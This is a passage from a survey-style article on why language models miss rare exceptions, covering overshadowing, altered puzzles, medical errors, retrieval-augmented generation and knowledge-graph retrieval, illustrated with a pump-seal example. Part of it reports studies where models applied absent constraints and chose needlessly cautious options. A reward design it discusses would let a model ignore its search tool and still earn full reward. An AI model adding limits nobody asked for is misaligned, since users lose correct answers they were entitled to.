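| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Invented events, dates | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Random tokens | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

The gains are large, at 11 to 28 percentage points, but both models still got more than half the answers wrong on three of the four tests. CoDA also needs the model's token probabilities and an extra run for each masked word. *ActiShade* (2026) notes that deleting a word can break the chain of reasoning in a multi-step question, and it adds random noise to the word instead.

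### Exceptions stated in the question

Much of the evidence on newer models comes from altered puzzles, which state the exception in the question, so the model has the information it needs. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles by changing a few words in each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 people tested did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5% on those and 50.5% on the originals.

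The models' memory of the riddles seems to be responsible. When Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each riddle, some models could complete many of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered one. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also supports this explanation, since every model tested did better when the simplified puzzle had a new setting that no longer resembled the original. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), eleven models were almost perfect on 25 famous logic puzzles but did significantly worse than people on altered versions, often repeating the memorised solution.

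None of the nine models in the riddle study used a thinking mode, and thinking may reduce the problem. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that scores dropped by more than 20% on average when classic probability puzzles were disguised. The lowest scores came from models that did not reason step by step. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle, the contestant should normally switch doors. Several models still advised switching in a reversed version where the right answer was to stay. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points but lowered the share for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models by less than one point.

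Reasoning can also lead a model to dismiss an exception. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem in which the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without reasoning got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, assumed the rabbits were temporarily infertile and used the Fibonacci sequence.

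Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much weight a condition carries. They asked seven open models whether to walk or drive to a car wash, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is always right, because the car has to be there. They compared this with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the car wash settled the matter, the preference for driving would be the same at every distance. Instead, all seven models followed almost the same curve for both trips, with the car-wash curve shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount:

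s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here s is the log-probability of walking minus that of driving, d is the distance, and δ is the effect of the condition. Six of the seven models recommended walking at 100 metres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but only because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. In these models the condition was one of several influences, and a strong enough association could outweigh it. *BrainBench* (2026) similarly argues that models encode the fact that a car must be present at a car wash but fail to use it in context.

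### Medical errors that missing facts do not explain

Medical hallucinations are hard to explain by missing knowledge alone. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested eleven models on seven kinds of task. It counts an output as a hallucination if it is false, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence in a way that could change a clinical decision. Physicians who audited the residual errors traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to gaps in knowledge. A database of medical facts would not by itself correct a model that has the facts but reasons about them incorrectly.

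The percentage covers only the errors that remained, so it is weak evidence of how often missing knowledge causes errors in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was over 97% accurate with step-by-step prompting, so few errors remained. The physicians also had to infer the cause of each error from what the model wrote. Step-by-step prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, which is consistent with a failure of reasoning, but Gekhman and colleagues show that thinking can also help a model recall facts.

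Models specialised in medicine did worse than general-purpose models. The median share of responses free of hallucination was 51.3% for the specialised models and 76.6% for the general-purpose ones. Size may explain part of this gap, as some of the specialised models had only 13 billion parameters.

A familiar association can cause an error about timing, as an informal test shows. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* (HLTH, 2026), from a health-industry events company, describes a short case in which a patient's dry cough began before she started enalapril, a blood-pressure drug. Several models blamed the drug, which is an ACE inhibitor, a class well known for causing dry cough. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so even though it had already concluded that the cough came first. Some models gave the same answer even after a prompt to draw up a timeline. In the terms used above, the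 drug and the cough are the common words, and the order of events is the short condition that the models fail to apply. However, a single case can't establish an error rate, and many mistakes about cause or time involve no competing familiar association, so the 64–72% is not a measure of overshadowing.

### Three ways to miss an exception

A model can get an exception wrong by not knowing it, by knowing it but ignoring it, or by applying it where it doesn't belong. Studies of overshadowing mostly look for the second error, but Li and colleagues show that the third is also common. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. In each pair, one question has a hidden constraint that rules out the easy option, such as a couch being too heavy to carry. The other question removes that constraint with one small edit, such as changing the couch to a lamp.

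All ten models tested, including reasoning models, chose the cautious option in 12–39% of the trials where nothing required it, compared with 10% for human raters. The five strongest missed a real constraint in at most 4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one but applied an absent constraint 18% of the time, so it would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of exceptions. Such a test can also make a remedy look better than it is. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a broader set of questions where the constraint applied, but did not help it tell the paired versions apart.

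The same approach would work for the pump. An engineer could ask the model about Leith with and without the log entry in the prompt, then keep the entry and ask about a second plant whose P40 takes the usual nitrile seal.

| Error | Leith, no log entry | Leith, with log entry | Second plant, with log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the exception | nitrile | fluorocarbon | nitrile |
| Ignores it | nitrile | nitrile | nitrile |
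| Misapplies it | either | fluorocarbon | fluorocarbon |
| Correct answer | fluorocarbon | fluorocarbon | nitrile |

The first row would also fit a case where the exception was published and the model had stored it, but nitrile overshadowed it, because the log entry could correct that error too. If the engineer had access to the model's probabilities, they could check whether the word "Leith" makes fluorocarbon more likely even without the log entry.

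The other two errors need different remedies. A model that ignores the entry, as also happens with retrieved documents, already has the evidence, so more of the same kind may not help. A model that misapplies the exception needs a clear statement that it covers only Leith and only the period since March 2026. The test also needs the question about the second plant, because a system that answered "fluorocarbon" for every P40 would pass if asked only about Leith.

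## Retrieving text: what it repairs and what it breaks

An engineer who already knows which log entry matters can paste it into the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program has to find the entry, and this step can introduce errors that the model would not have made on its own. In this section, "hallucination" means a false answer, except in the legal studies, where the term also covers claims that the cited source does not support.

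### The steps, and where errors enter

*Beyond the Parameters* (Bansal and Agarwal, 2026) describes the standard design for retrieving text. A developer splits a collection of documents into short passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a component called the retriever ranks the passages and picks the top few. The program adds these to the prompt, and the model answers.

Retrievers match questions to passages in two main ways. Sparse retrieval scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, and BM25 is the usual formula. Dense retrieval uses neural networks to turn the question q and each passage p into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores the passage by how similar the two lists are:

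f(q, p) = sim(Enc_Q(q), Enc_P(p))

Here Enc_Q and Enc_P are the networks that encode questions and passages, and sim measures similarity. Dense retrieval can match "gasket" to "seal", which BM25 cannot, but BM25 is better at finding an exact part number.

| Step | Typical error | At Leith |
|---|---|---|
| Collect documents | The fact is in none of them | Nobody uploaded the maintenance log |
| Split | A passage loses the heading or condition that explains it | The log entry no longer mentions Leith |
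| Index | A rare name gets nearly the same embedding as a similar one | The P40 is hard to tell from the P45 |
| Match | Related passages rank above the one with the answer | Dealers' pages fill the top places |
| Insert | Passages distract from or contradict each other | An old data sheet arrives with the log entry |
| Answer | The model ignores a correct passage or repeats a wrong one | The model reads the log entry and still answers nitrile |

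A good retriever cannot make up for missing documents. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) describes an index of 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia. None of the retrieval methods tried on it found the answer to any of 500 PopQA questions about obscure subjects.

### What the early experiments found

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether retrieval would make GPT-Neo models less dependent on how often a fact appears in training. They first gave the models the 300 words of Wikipedia around the correct answer, without any search. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts, and the models now did best, rather than worst, on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Human annotators had shown the same pattern. The researchers then used BM25 to retrieve three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. The models still beat their closed-book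 scores at every level of rarity, although BM25 itself did slightly worse on rarer facts. The setting favoured retrieval because the questions came from a collection with answers in Wikipedia.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* reports a similar benefit on PopQA from a single retrieved paragraph. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, using the dense retriever Contriever, beat the much larger GPT-3 davinci-003, which had no retrieval. Adding retrieval to davinci-003 raised its accuracy by 7 percentage points overall, but on popular subjects it helped little or reduced accuracy.

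| davinci-003's answer | Share of questions | How often the retrieved paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Right only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Wrong both ways | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval raised accuracy from about 51% to 84% when the retrieved paragraph contained the answer, but lowered it from about 22% to 10% when it did not. The paragraph lacked the answer for 58% of the questions, so most of the harm came from failed searches. A stronger model has more correct answers to lose when a search fails, which is one reason to retrieve only for some questions.

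### Rare names are harder to find

Dense retrievers are neural networks trained on text, so they share some of language models' trouble with rare entities. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that compressing a passage into one embedding keeps its general meaning but can blur rare names and serial numbers. The retriever can then return a similar but wrong document, such as the data sheet for a different pump.

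*RPDR* measured how often the top ten retrieved passages contained the answer to a PopQA question. NV-Embed, a strong dense retriever, scored 89.9% for well-known entities and 55.0% for rare ones. BM25 did better on rare entities (62.6%) than on well-known ones (53.8%). *RPDR* then trained Contriever on 22,000 generated questions about rare entities, chosen because another network could reconstruct their wording from the embedding. This raised Contriever's score for rare entities from 52.3% to 74.5%. Training on randomly chosen generated questions raised it to 66.8%, so most of the gain came from practice on rare entities. *RPDR* built its training questions from Wikidata triples and templates, much as PopQA did, so the gain might be smaller for an engineer's freely worded questions.

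*With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi et al., 2026) looked for entities that a retriever tends to miss whatever the query. It took random entities from Wikidata and used each one's related entities as queries, for example searching for St. Martin's Church with the Wikipedia paragraph on Romanesque architecture. One retriever, Contriever, ranked the target in the top 50 of 800 candidates about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random ranking. These queries are much vaguer than a question that names its subject, so the 11% does not predict how often an ordinary search would fail.

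An entity's embedding predicts fairly well, before anyone builds the index, whether the retriever will miss it. Taghavi and colleagues added background text from Wikipedia to documents that mentioned entities likely to be missed, which improved ranking for all eight retrievers they tested. This remedy needs a reference source that describes the entity. A small manufacturer like Harrow would probably not have a Wikipedia article, so someone at the plant would have to write the description.

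### Passages that are related but insufficient

A retriever can find a passage about the right subject that does not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if and only if it supports some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition correctly to 93% of 115 difficult, human-labelled examples.

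Models abstained less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. This was partly because the models could now answer more questions correctly. But when the retrieved context was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any relevant-looking text makes a model more confident. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may abstain more appropriately.

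Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict, because the leading models were still right on 35–62% of such questions. Some of these correct answers came from memory or a lucky guess, and others came from passages that supplied the one step the model was missing. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain, which raised the share of correct answers among the questions the system answered by 2–10%.

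The definition does not require the supported answer to be true. A data sheet that lists nitrile as the P40's seal material could well pass a sufficiency check, because it contains a plausible answer to the question about Leith. Although the check detects when a text has no answer, it can still pass one that leaves out an exception.

### Passages that contradict the model

A retrieved passage sometimes contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and altered the answers in the accompanying documents. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time.

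The models were less likely to accept large errors in a document than small ones. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the original document gave 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted the document's figure when it was changed to 45 mg, but when it was changed to 300 mg, GPT-4o rejected it and answered 20 mg again. Models were also more likely to accept the document's answer when they were less confident in their own. Adding four more documents made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt the wrong document's answer, but lowered their overall accuracy.

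Newer models still follow false passages. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions, and GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time. The rate fell to 84.0% when GPT-5.5 first gave its own answer and then saw the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In that setting, models kept their answers more often when the subject was popular. These prompts included no instruction on how to treat the sentence, which probably raised the rates. When told to use their own knowledge, five models followed the sentence 6–71% of the time.

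Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, show why this matters most for facts a model has never learned. They wrote a true, a false and an uninformative passage for each of 3,629 questions about news events. They told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge and, if the two conflicted, to give the answer they believed correct. With the false passage, GPT-5.1 gave the passage's answer to 42.7% of questions about events before its training data ended, and to 92.0% of those about later events. Without a passage, the models could answer at most 10% of the questions about later events, so they had little knowledge to check the passage against. The same is true when a model is asked about the Leith log or the supplier of the P40's seal. Retrieval helps most with such facts, but if the document is wrong, the answer is likely to be wrong too.

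Asking a model to check a retrieved passage can make its answers worse. One of Lai and Huang's prompts told the model to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from the passage or abstain. On the earlier events, GPT-5.1's rate of false answers rose from 42.7% to 74.8%. With true passages, its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it abstained. The prompt had kept the model from using its own knowledge, which was its best means of catching errors in the passage. Another prompt, which warned of misleading passages and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge, recovered 82.5–98.9% of the correct answers that the first prompt had lost on these events.

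That remedy suits a passage that is wrong about a familiar fact, but the same instruction might lead the model to reject the Leith log entry, which is true even though it contradicts a familiar pattern. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) notes a similar problem with facts that change over time, where a system sometimes relies on its outdated memory instead of a current source.

Another approach is to have the model identify the conflict before it answers. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write down the passage's answer and its own, identify the claim on which they differed, and then decide. On questions with deliberately misleading passages, this raised accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%. Most of that gain came from simply telling the model to override the passage when it conflicted with established facts, which raised accuracy to 73.5%.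 The model scored only 44.7% with no passage at all, so even the misleading passages must have contained something useful.

A model can also give a wrong answer and flag the problem in the same reply. In an example from *Cited but Unused* (2026), edited passages put the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* in 2029. Qwen2.5-14B output that year as its answer, followed by a comment that the dates seemed unusually high. This warning to the user is lost if a program extracts only the date.

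### When the exception is in another passage

Suppose an engineer asks, "Which seal does the P40 at Leith need?" The log's title page names the plant, but the entry reads "March 2026: hotter liquid, Unit 3 now on fluorocarbon." A separate equipment list shows that Unit 3 is a P40. When the program splits the log, it separates the entry from the title page, and the entry doesn't contain "P40", "Leith" or "seal". The data sheet and several dealers' pages contain both "P40" and "seal", so they fill the top places. The model answers nitrile and cites the data sheet.

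The checks described above are unlikely to catch this error, because the data sheet is genuine, contains a plausible answer, and agrees with the answer the model would have given without it.

Legal texts have this structure throughout, because one paragraph often sets the condition for another. *CRAwLeR*, a student thesis (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026), gives the example of a rule that entitles the police to reimbursement of their costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". Only paragraph 4(1) specifies that these are cases where an officer fails to complete training through their own fault. Someone who asks whose costs qualify for reimbursement when an officer is at fault needs the reimbursement rule, which mentions neither training nor fault.

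Jalocha and Michelsen built Danish and Polish tests from such cross-references. In their main method, a language model read the whole document and wrote a short explanation to attach to each passage before indexing. The correct passage was among the top ten for at most 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. The researchers had removed questions that a retriever could answer without the cross-reference, so ordinary legal searches should succeed more often. About a fifth of the questions they checked by hand were flawed. They blame most of the remaining failures on the explanations rather than the retriever. A good explanation for the Leith entry would identify its subject as the seal of a P40 pump at the Leith plant, and writing it would require the equipment list as well as the log.

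*CA-RAG* (2026) found a related pattern in generated legal documents. In sections on sharing data with third parties, standard RAG often retrieved the general policy but omitted the safeguards attached to it, such as required contract clauses, so the text read well but was incomplete. Even when every relevant clause is retrieved, the model may combine them incorrectly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading models scored 100% on 43 simple questions about eligibility under a statute, but did much worse when the rules contained exceptions to exceptions.

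### Legal research tools

Commercial legal tools show the combined effect of these failures. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested research assistants from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve material from the companies' own legal databases. The tools hallucinated on roughly 17–33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. In one case, a tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. Older cases that apply the test closely match a question about abortion law, but the overruling is in a later decision.

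Those products have probably changed since. The closest newer evidence is HalluHard, where hallucination rates stayed above 30% even with web search. The two results are not directly comparable, because HalluHard mostly counts individual claims rather than whole answers, and only one of its four subjects was law.

*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) examined a RAG system for questions about AI policy. Governments reuse each other's terms, so the retriever sometimes returned a passage from the wrong country. It also tended to favour passages that resembled the question over those that met all of its conditions. Better retrieval scores therefore did not always lead to better answers. A search for the Leith seal could likewise return another plant's log.

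### Agents that search repeatedly

The systems described so far mostly search once. An agent can read the results, rewrite its query and search again. At Leith it might look up the plant's equipment list, learn that the pump is called Unit 3, and search the log for that name.

*Think Before You Link* (2026) tested this approach on entity linking, the task of matching a name to the right database entry. A model that handles both images and text searched Wikipedia repeatedly while reasoning. It beat the previous best system by 6.9% overall and by up to 23.3% on the rarest entities. Adding retrieval improved an 8-billion-parameter version by 3.8% on the full test and by 18.8% on entities with few Wikidata entries. Reasoning without retrieval made no significant difference on rare entities. This contrasts with the finding that thinking helps models recall obscure Wikipedia facts, perhaps because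 the smaller model had stored little about these entities. Failed retrieval still caused 72% of the remaining errors.

An agent linking a name can stop once it finds the one correct entry, but it has no similar way to tell whether it has missed an exception. If it finds nitrile on the manufacturer's data sheet, the answer looks complete and the agent has little reason to keep looking. *CA-RAG* also tested two methods that retrieve again while the model is writing, and found that they made the text more coherent locally but still left out obligations that depended on other parts of the rules.

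*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) proposes that a search on a regulatory question should end when the system has every rule that governs the case, including exceptions, rather than when it finds one answer. People often leave out the detail that decides which exception applies, so the system has to look for all of them. Searching for similar wording is a poor way to find all these rules, so Ju and Lee recorded which article cites or delegates to which in 12 Korean regulatory documents, so that their system could follow those links from one rule to the next.

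## How a knowledge graph supplies a relation to a model

The links that Ju and Lee recorded between legal articles form a simple graph. A knowledge graph can hold relations of any kind, so the node for the P40 could link to its maker, its seal and the plants that use it. A system still has to find the right node, select the relevant triples and put them in the prompt.

### From question to answer

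Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, described an early version that needs no training. For the question "Who is the author of *Lady Susan*?", the system takes these steps:

1. Pick out the entity that the question names, *Lady Susan*.
2. Match it to a node in the graph (entity linking).
3. Collect every triple that contains the node.
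4. Turn each triple into text by joining its parts, as in "(Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen)".
5. Compare the embedding of each triple with that of the question, and keep the ten most similar triples.
6. Put these above the question, with a line that introduces them as facts useful for answering it.

The model then answers from this prompt. The ranking in step 5 matters because an entity can have too many triples to include in the prompt. In WebQSP, a set of questions based on an older general knowledge graph called Freebase, the entities in 27% of the questions had more than 1,000 triples.

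Entity linking can fail before the ranking starts. On Mintaka, a set of more complex questions, the triples around the correct entities contained the answer 40% of the time. When a linking program found the entities instead, the figure fell to 22%.

Including triples two links away raised the 40% to 62%, but the share of questions with an answer in the top ten triples rose only from 25.4% to 26.7%. The wider search found many more answers, but it also brought in so many irrelevant triples that most of the added answers ranked too low to reach the top ten.

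Li, Miao and Li (2024), in *Simple Is Effective*, added distance to the ranking. Their system, SubgraphRAG, gives an entity the value 1 if it appears in the question and 0 otherwise. It then averages the values of each entity's neighbours over several rounds, separately for each direction of the links, so an entity two links away from those in the question first gets a value above zero in the second round. A small neural network combines these values with the embeddings of the question and of a triple's three parts to estimate how likely the triple is to be useful. It scores the triples in parallel, and the developer chooses how many to keep. Nobody knows which triples would help a model most, so the researchers trained the network on a substitute for them, such as the shortest paths between the question's entities and the known answer.

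### Three ways to write the Leith rule

Step 4 of Baek and colleagues' method writes out triples without qualifiers. Suppose the engineers at Leith recorded their change of seal as approval A17. They could enter the change in a graph in three forms.

| Form | Entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bare triple | (P40, seal material, fluorocarbon) | Wrong, because it covers every P40 and contradicts the nitrile triple |
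| Qualified triple | (P40, seal material, fluorocarbon)[location: Leith plant, start time: March 2026] | Right, if the system reads the qualifiers |
| Separate node | (A17, pump, P40), (A17, location, Leith plant), (A17, seal material, fluorocarbon), (A17, start time, March 2026) | Right, but the path from the P40 to its seal has two links instead of one |

Renaming the relation to "seal material at Leith since March 2026" would make the bare triple true. But every exception would then need its own relation, and a search for "seal material" would miss them all.

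Wikidata uses the qualified form, and its query language, SPARQL, can test the qualifiers. With readable names in place of Wikidata's numbered identifiers, this query asks which seal material applies at Leith now:

```sparql
SELECT ?material WHERE {
  wd:HarrowP40 p:sealMaterial ?statement .
  ?statement ps:sealMaterial ?material ;
             pq:location wd:LeithPlant ;
             pq:startTime ?start .
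  FILTER (?start <= NOW())
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?statement pq:endTime ?end .
    FILTER (?end <= NOW())
  }
}
```

Names that begin with a question mark are blanks for the database to fill in. The query looks for a statement about the P40's seal material whose location is Leith, whose start time has passed and which has not ended. It returns fluorocarbon. Without the location and time conditions, it would return both fluorocarbon and nitrile, unless an editor had marked one as preferred.

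The same query for a second plant returns nothing, because no statement names that plant. The system then has to look for a statement that names no location, and that statement gives nitrile. The triples do not contain the rule that a specific statement overrides a general one, so a developer has to write it.

A query has an exact meaning and, as Hogan and colleagues point out, returns every match in the graph. However, most users cannot write one. If a model translates their question into a query and omits the location, the query returns both seals.

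The separate node can also have other relations, such as who signed the approval and which earlier approval it replaced. But it makes the path from the P40 to the seal longer. Baek and colleagues' system collects only triples that contain the P40, so it would find that A17 concerns the P40 but not which seal A17 specifies. Training on shortest paths would treat the start date as irrelevant, because the date is not on any path from the P40 or Leith to fluorocarbon.

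### Extracting a connected subgraph

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, retrieve a connected piece of the graph, so that the model can see how the facts relate to each other. Their system gives the k nodes most similar to the question prizes from k down to 1, does the same for links, and gives everything else zero. It then looks for the connected subgraph with the highest score:

score = node prizes + link prizes − C × number of links

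C is a fixed penalty per link. This selection task is known as the Prize-Collecting Steiner Tree problem. The result can include a node without a prize if it connects nodes that have one, so A17 could appear even though its name resembles nothing in the question.

The choice of C can change the answer. For example, a graph might contain the separate-node version of the Leith rule and the plain triple (P40, seal material, nitrile). In this example, the P40 has a prize of 2, and the Leith plant and each "seal material" link have a prize of 1.

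| Subgraph | Links | Prizes | Score, C = 0.5 | Score, C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P40 alone | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| P40 and nitrile | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | **2.2** |
| P40, nitrile, A17, Leith and fluorocarbon | 4 | 5 | **3.0** | 1.8 |
| The same, with the start date | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

At the lower cost, the model receives both seals and the location, but not the date. At the higher cost, it receives only nitrile. A preference for small subgraphs therefore makes exceptions stored as separate nodes less likely to be included. *AGRAG* (2025) gives a medical example in which the smallest connecting subgraph holds just two triples about the kidney and would probably lead a model to the wrong answer, "tumors". Its method instead keeps adding links as long as each one improves the ratio of cost to relevance. The basic algorithm is still in use, for example as the starting point for *Towards a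 Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026).

The model also needs the subgraph in a form it can read. He and colleagues supply it as both a learned embedding and a written list of nodes and links. When they gave a model the whole graph only as an embedding and asked which animal was in the bushes, it answered "deer" and cited nodes and links that did not exist. With the retrieved list, the model correctly answered "elephant".

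### Letting the model walk the graph

In *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the language model chooses where to search next in the knowledge graph. To find the majority party of the country where Canberra is, for example, a program lists all the relations attached to Canberra, and the model chooses up to three, such as "capital of". The program looks up the entities these relations lead to, and the model chooses the most promising ones. The model then judges whether the paths found so far are enough to answer the question. If they are not, the search continues from the chosen entities, up to three steps from Canberra.

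With N paths and D steps, this takes at most 2ND + D + 1 calls to the model, or 22 when N and D are both three. *DAGR* (Six, Dufraisse and de Chalendar, 2025) reports an average of 15.9 calls per WebQSP question for Think-on-Graph and 4.3 for its own method, which breaks the question into simpler ones and retrieves a subgraph for each.

The graph in the Canberra example had no "majority party" relation. The model found the triple (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese) and supplied Albanese's party from memory. Combining the graph with memory makes the system more useful when the graph has gaps, but a reader can check only part of the answer against the graph. If the whole search fails, the model answers entirely from memory, and it will often give the usual case when the correct answer is an exception.

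*Search-on-Graph-R1* (Sun, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search more efficiently. The model has one tool, which takes a list of entities and a direction and returns the triples that lead into or out of those entities. To find the capital of the state whose major export is apple trees, the model can go from "apple tree" to an intermediate node, then to Washington, then to Olympia. Freebase uses intermediate nodes, which are much like approval A17, for relations with several parts.

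The researchers first had a model with 235 billion parameters search the graph, using the correct database query for each question as a guide. They trained the smaller model on the successful searches, and then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = format × correct × max(0.3, 1 − 0.05 × excess searches)

"Format" is 1 if the model searched at least once and finished with a properly formatted answer, and "correct" is 1 if the answer matched exactly. Each is otherwise 0. "Excess searches" counts the searches above a limit set for each collection of questions. Two excess searches reduce the reward for a correct answer to 0.9. On questions it answered correctly, the trained model averaged 1.9 to 4.8 searches, depending on the collection.

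The researchers describe the graph as the model's only source of knowledge, but the reward does not enforce this. A model could search once, ignore the result and still receive the full reward by answering correctly from memory. The researchers also supplied the correct starting entities, so their results exclude entity-linking errors.

Rewarding short searches could make a model miss exceptions. The link between A17 and the P40 points to the P40, so a model that retrieved only the P40's outgoing triples would find nitrile and might stop there.

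### Checking the answer against the graph

A model may ignore or misread the triples in its prompt, even when they are the right ones. A system can therefore check the draft answer before the user sees it. It splits the answer into claims, writes each claim as a triple and looks for that triple in the graph. A match supports the claim, while a conflicting triple suggests an error that the model should correct. If the graph contains neither, the claim remains unverified.

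*Graph-based Approaches and Functionalities in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes several systems that revise their answers in a loop. One, MedGraphRAG, drafts a medical answer from a small subgraph and then has the model improve the draft over a few rounds. In others, a separate evaluator scores the evidence or a partial answer and can trigger a new search.

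A check that ignores qualifiers will miss the error about Leith. The draft "The P40 at Leith takes a nitrile seal" becomes the triple (P40, seal material, nitrile), which is in the graph, so the draft passes. To catch the error, the system has to keep "at Leith" as part of the claim and look for a more specific statement in the graph.

*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) prevents unsupported steps during reasoning instead of looking for them afterwards. The model can write only triples that exist in the graph, starting with those that contain the question's entity and then moving to their neighbours. It therefore can't invent a link, but it can still choose the wrong one, such as the nitrile triple.

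### Curated and extracted graphs

In a curated graph such as Wikidata, human editors can mark an outdated statement as deprecated. Hogan and colleagues note that these graphs hold billions of facts, but still only a tiny fraction of what the largest text collections contain. They would probably not include a small firm's pumps, and certainly not a private maintenance log. The Leith plant would have to build its own graph, by hand or by having a model extract one from its documents.

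Microsoft's GraphRAG, introduced in *From Local to Global* (2024), takes the second approach. It splits documents into chunks and prompts a language model to list and briefly describe the entities and relationships in each. The model can also extract claims about the entities, such as dates and events. Zhu and colleagues consider extracted graphs easier to update and adapt to a particular field than curated ones, but the quality of extracted graphs depends on the model that builds them.

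A model that reads only the Leith log entry might extract (Unit 3, uses, fluorocarbon), with no connection to the P40 or to Leith. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) attributes irrelevant triples, contradictions and scattered duplicates of the same entity to processing each chunk separately in this way. *Less is More* (2025) shows that unless the duplicates are merged, searching such a graph amounts to picking separate triples, so any advantage over ordinary retrieval comes from the merging. At Leith, merging means recognising that Unit 3 in the log is the P40 on the equipment list.

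Estimates of extraction errors depend on what researchers count. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) found problems in 2.4% of 6,014 extracted triples. Most of the flawed triples were related to the source text but not directly stated in it, while 0.65% of all triples had no basis in the text and 0.27% distorted its meaning. *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (2026) estimates that small models extracted about 71% of the true facts from short stories about family relationships.

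These results are compatible, because a model can extract few false triples and still miss many true ones. Missing facts matter most when an answer depends on several links. If a model had an independent 71% chance of extracting each fact, it would extract all three links in a three-step chain about 36% of the time.

Neither figure measures how often extraction drops a condition. A grader might well accept (P40, seal material, fluorocarbon) as a fair reading of the log, even though it leaves out the condition. *A2RAG* (2026) warns that a system relying only on a graph built this way can give plausible but wrong answers when the missing qualifiers matter.

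The model that extracts relations can also add its own associations to the graph. *GraphMERT* (2025) found that a language model replaced the defined meanings of biomedical relations with its own and systematically reversed some relations. Giving it several examples did not reliably correct this. A familiar but wrong association could therefore enter the graph as if a document had stated it.

Filtering the graph afterwards has a similar risk. *Less is More* uses a language model to score the reliability of each triple and removes those with low scores. The model scores each triple without its source, so it could give a true exception a low score because the exception looks unlikely.

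### Fixed labels and written descriptions

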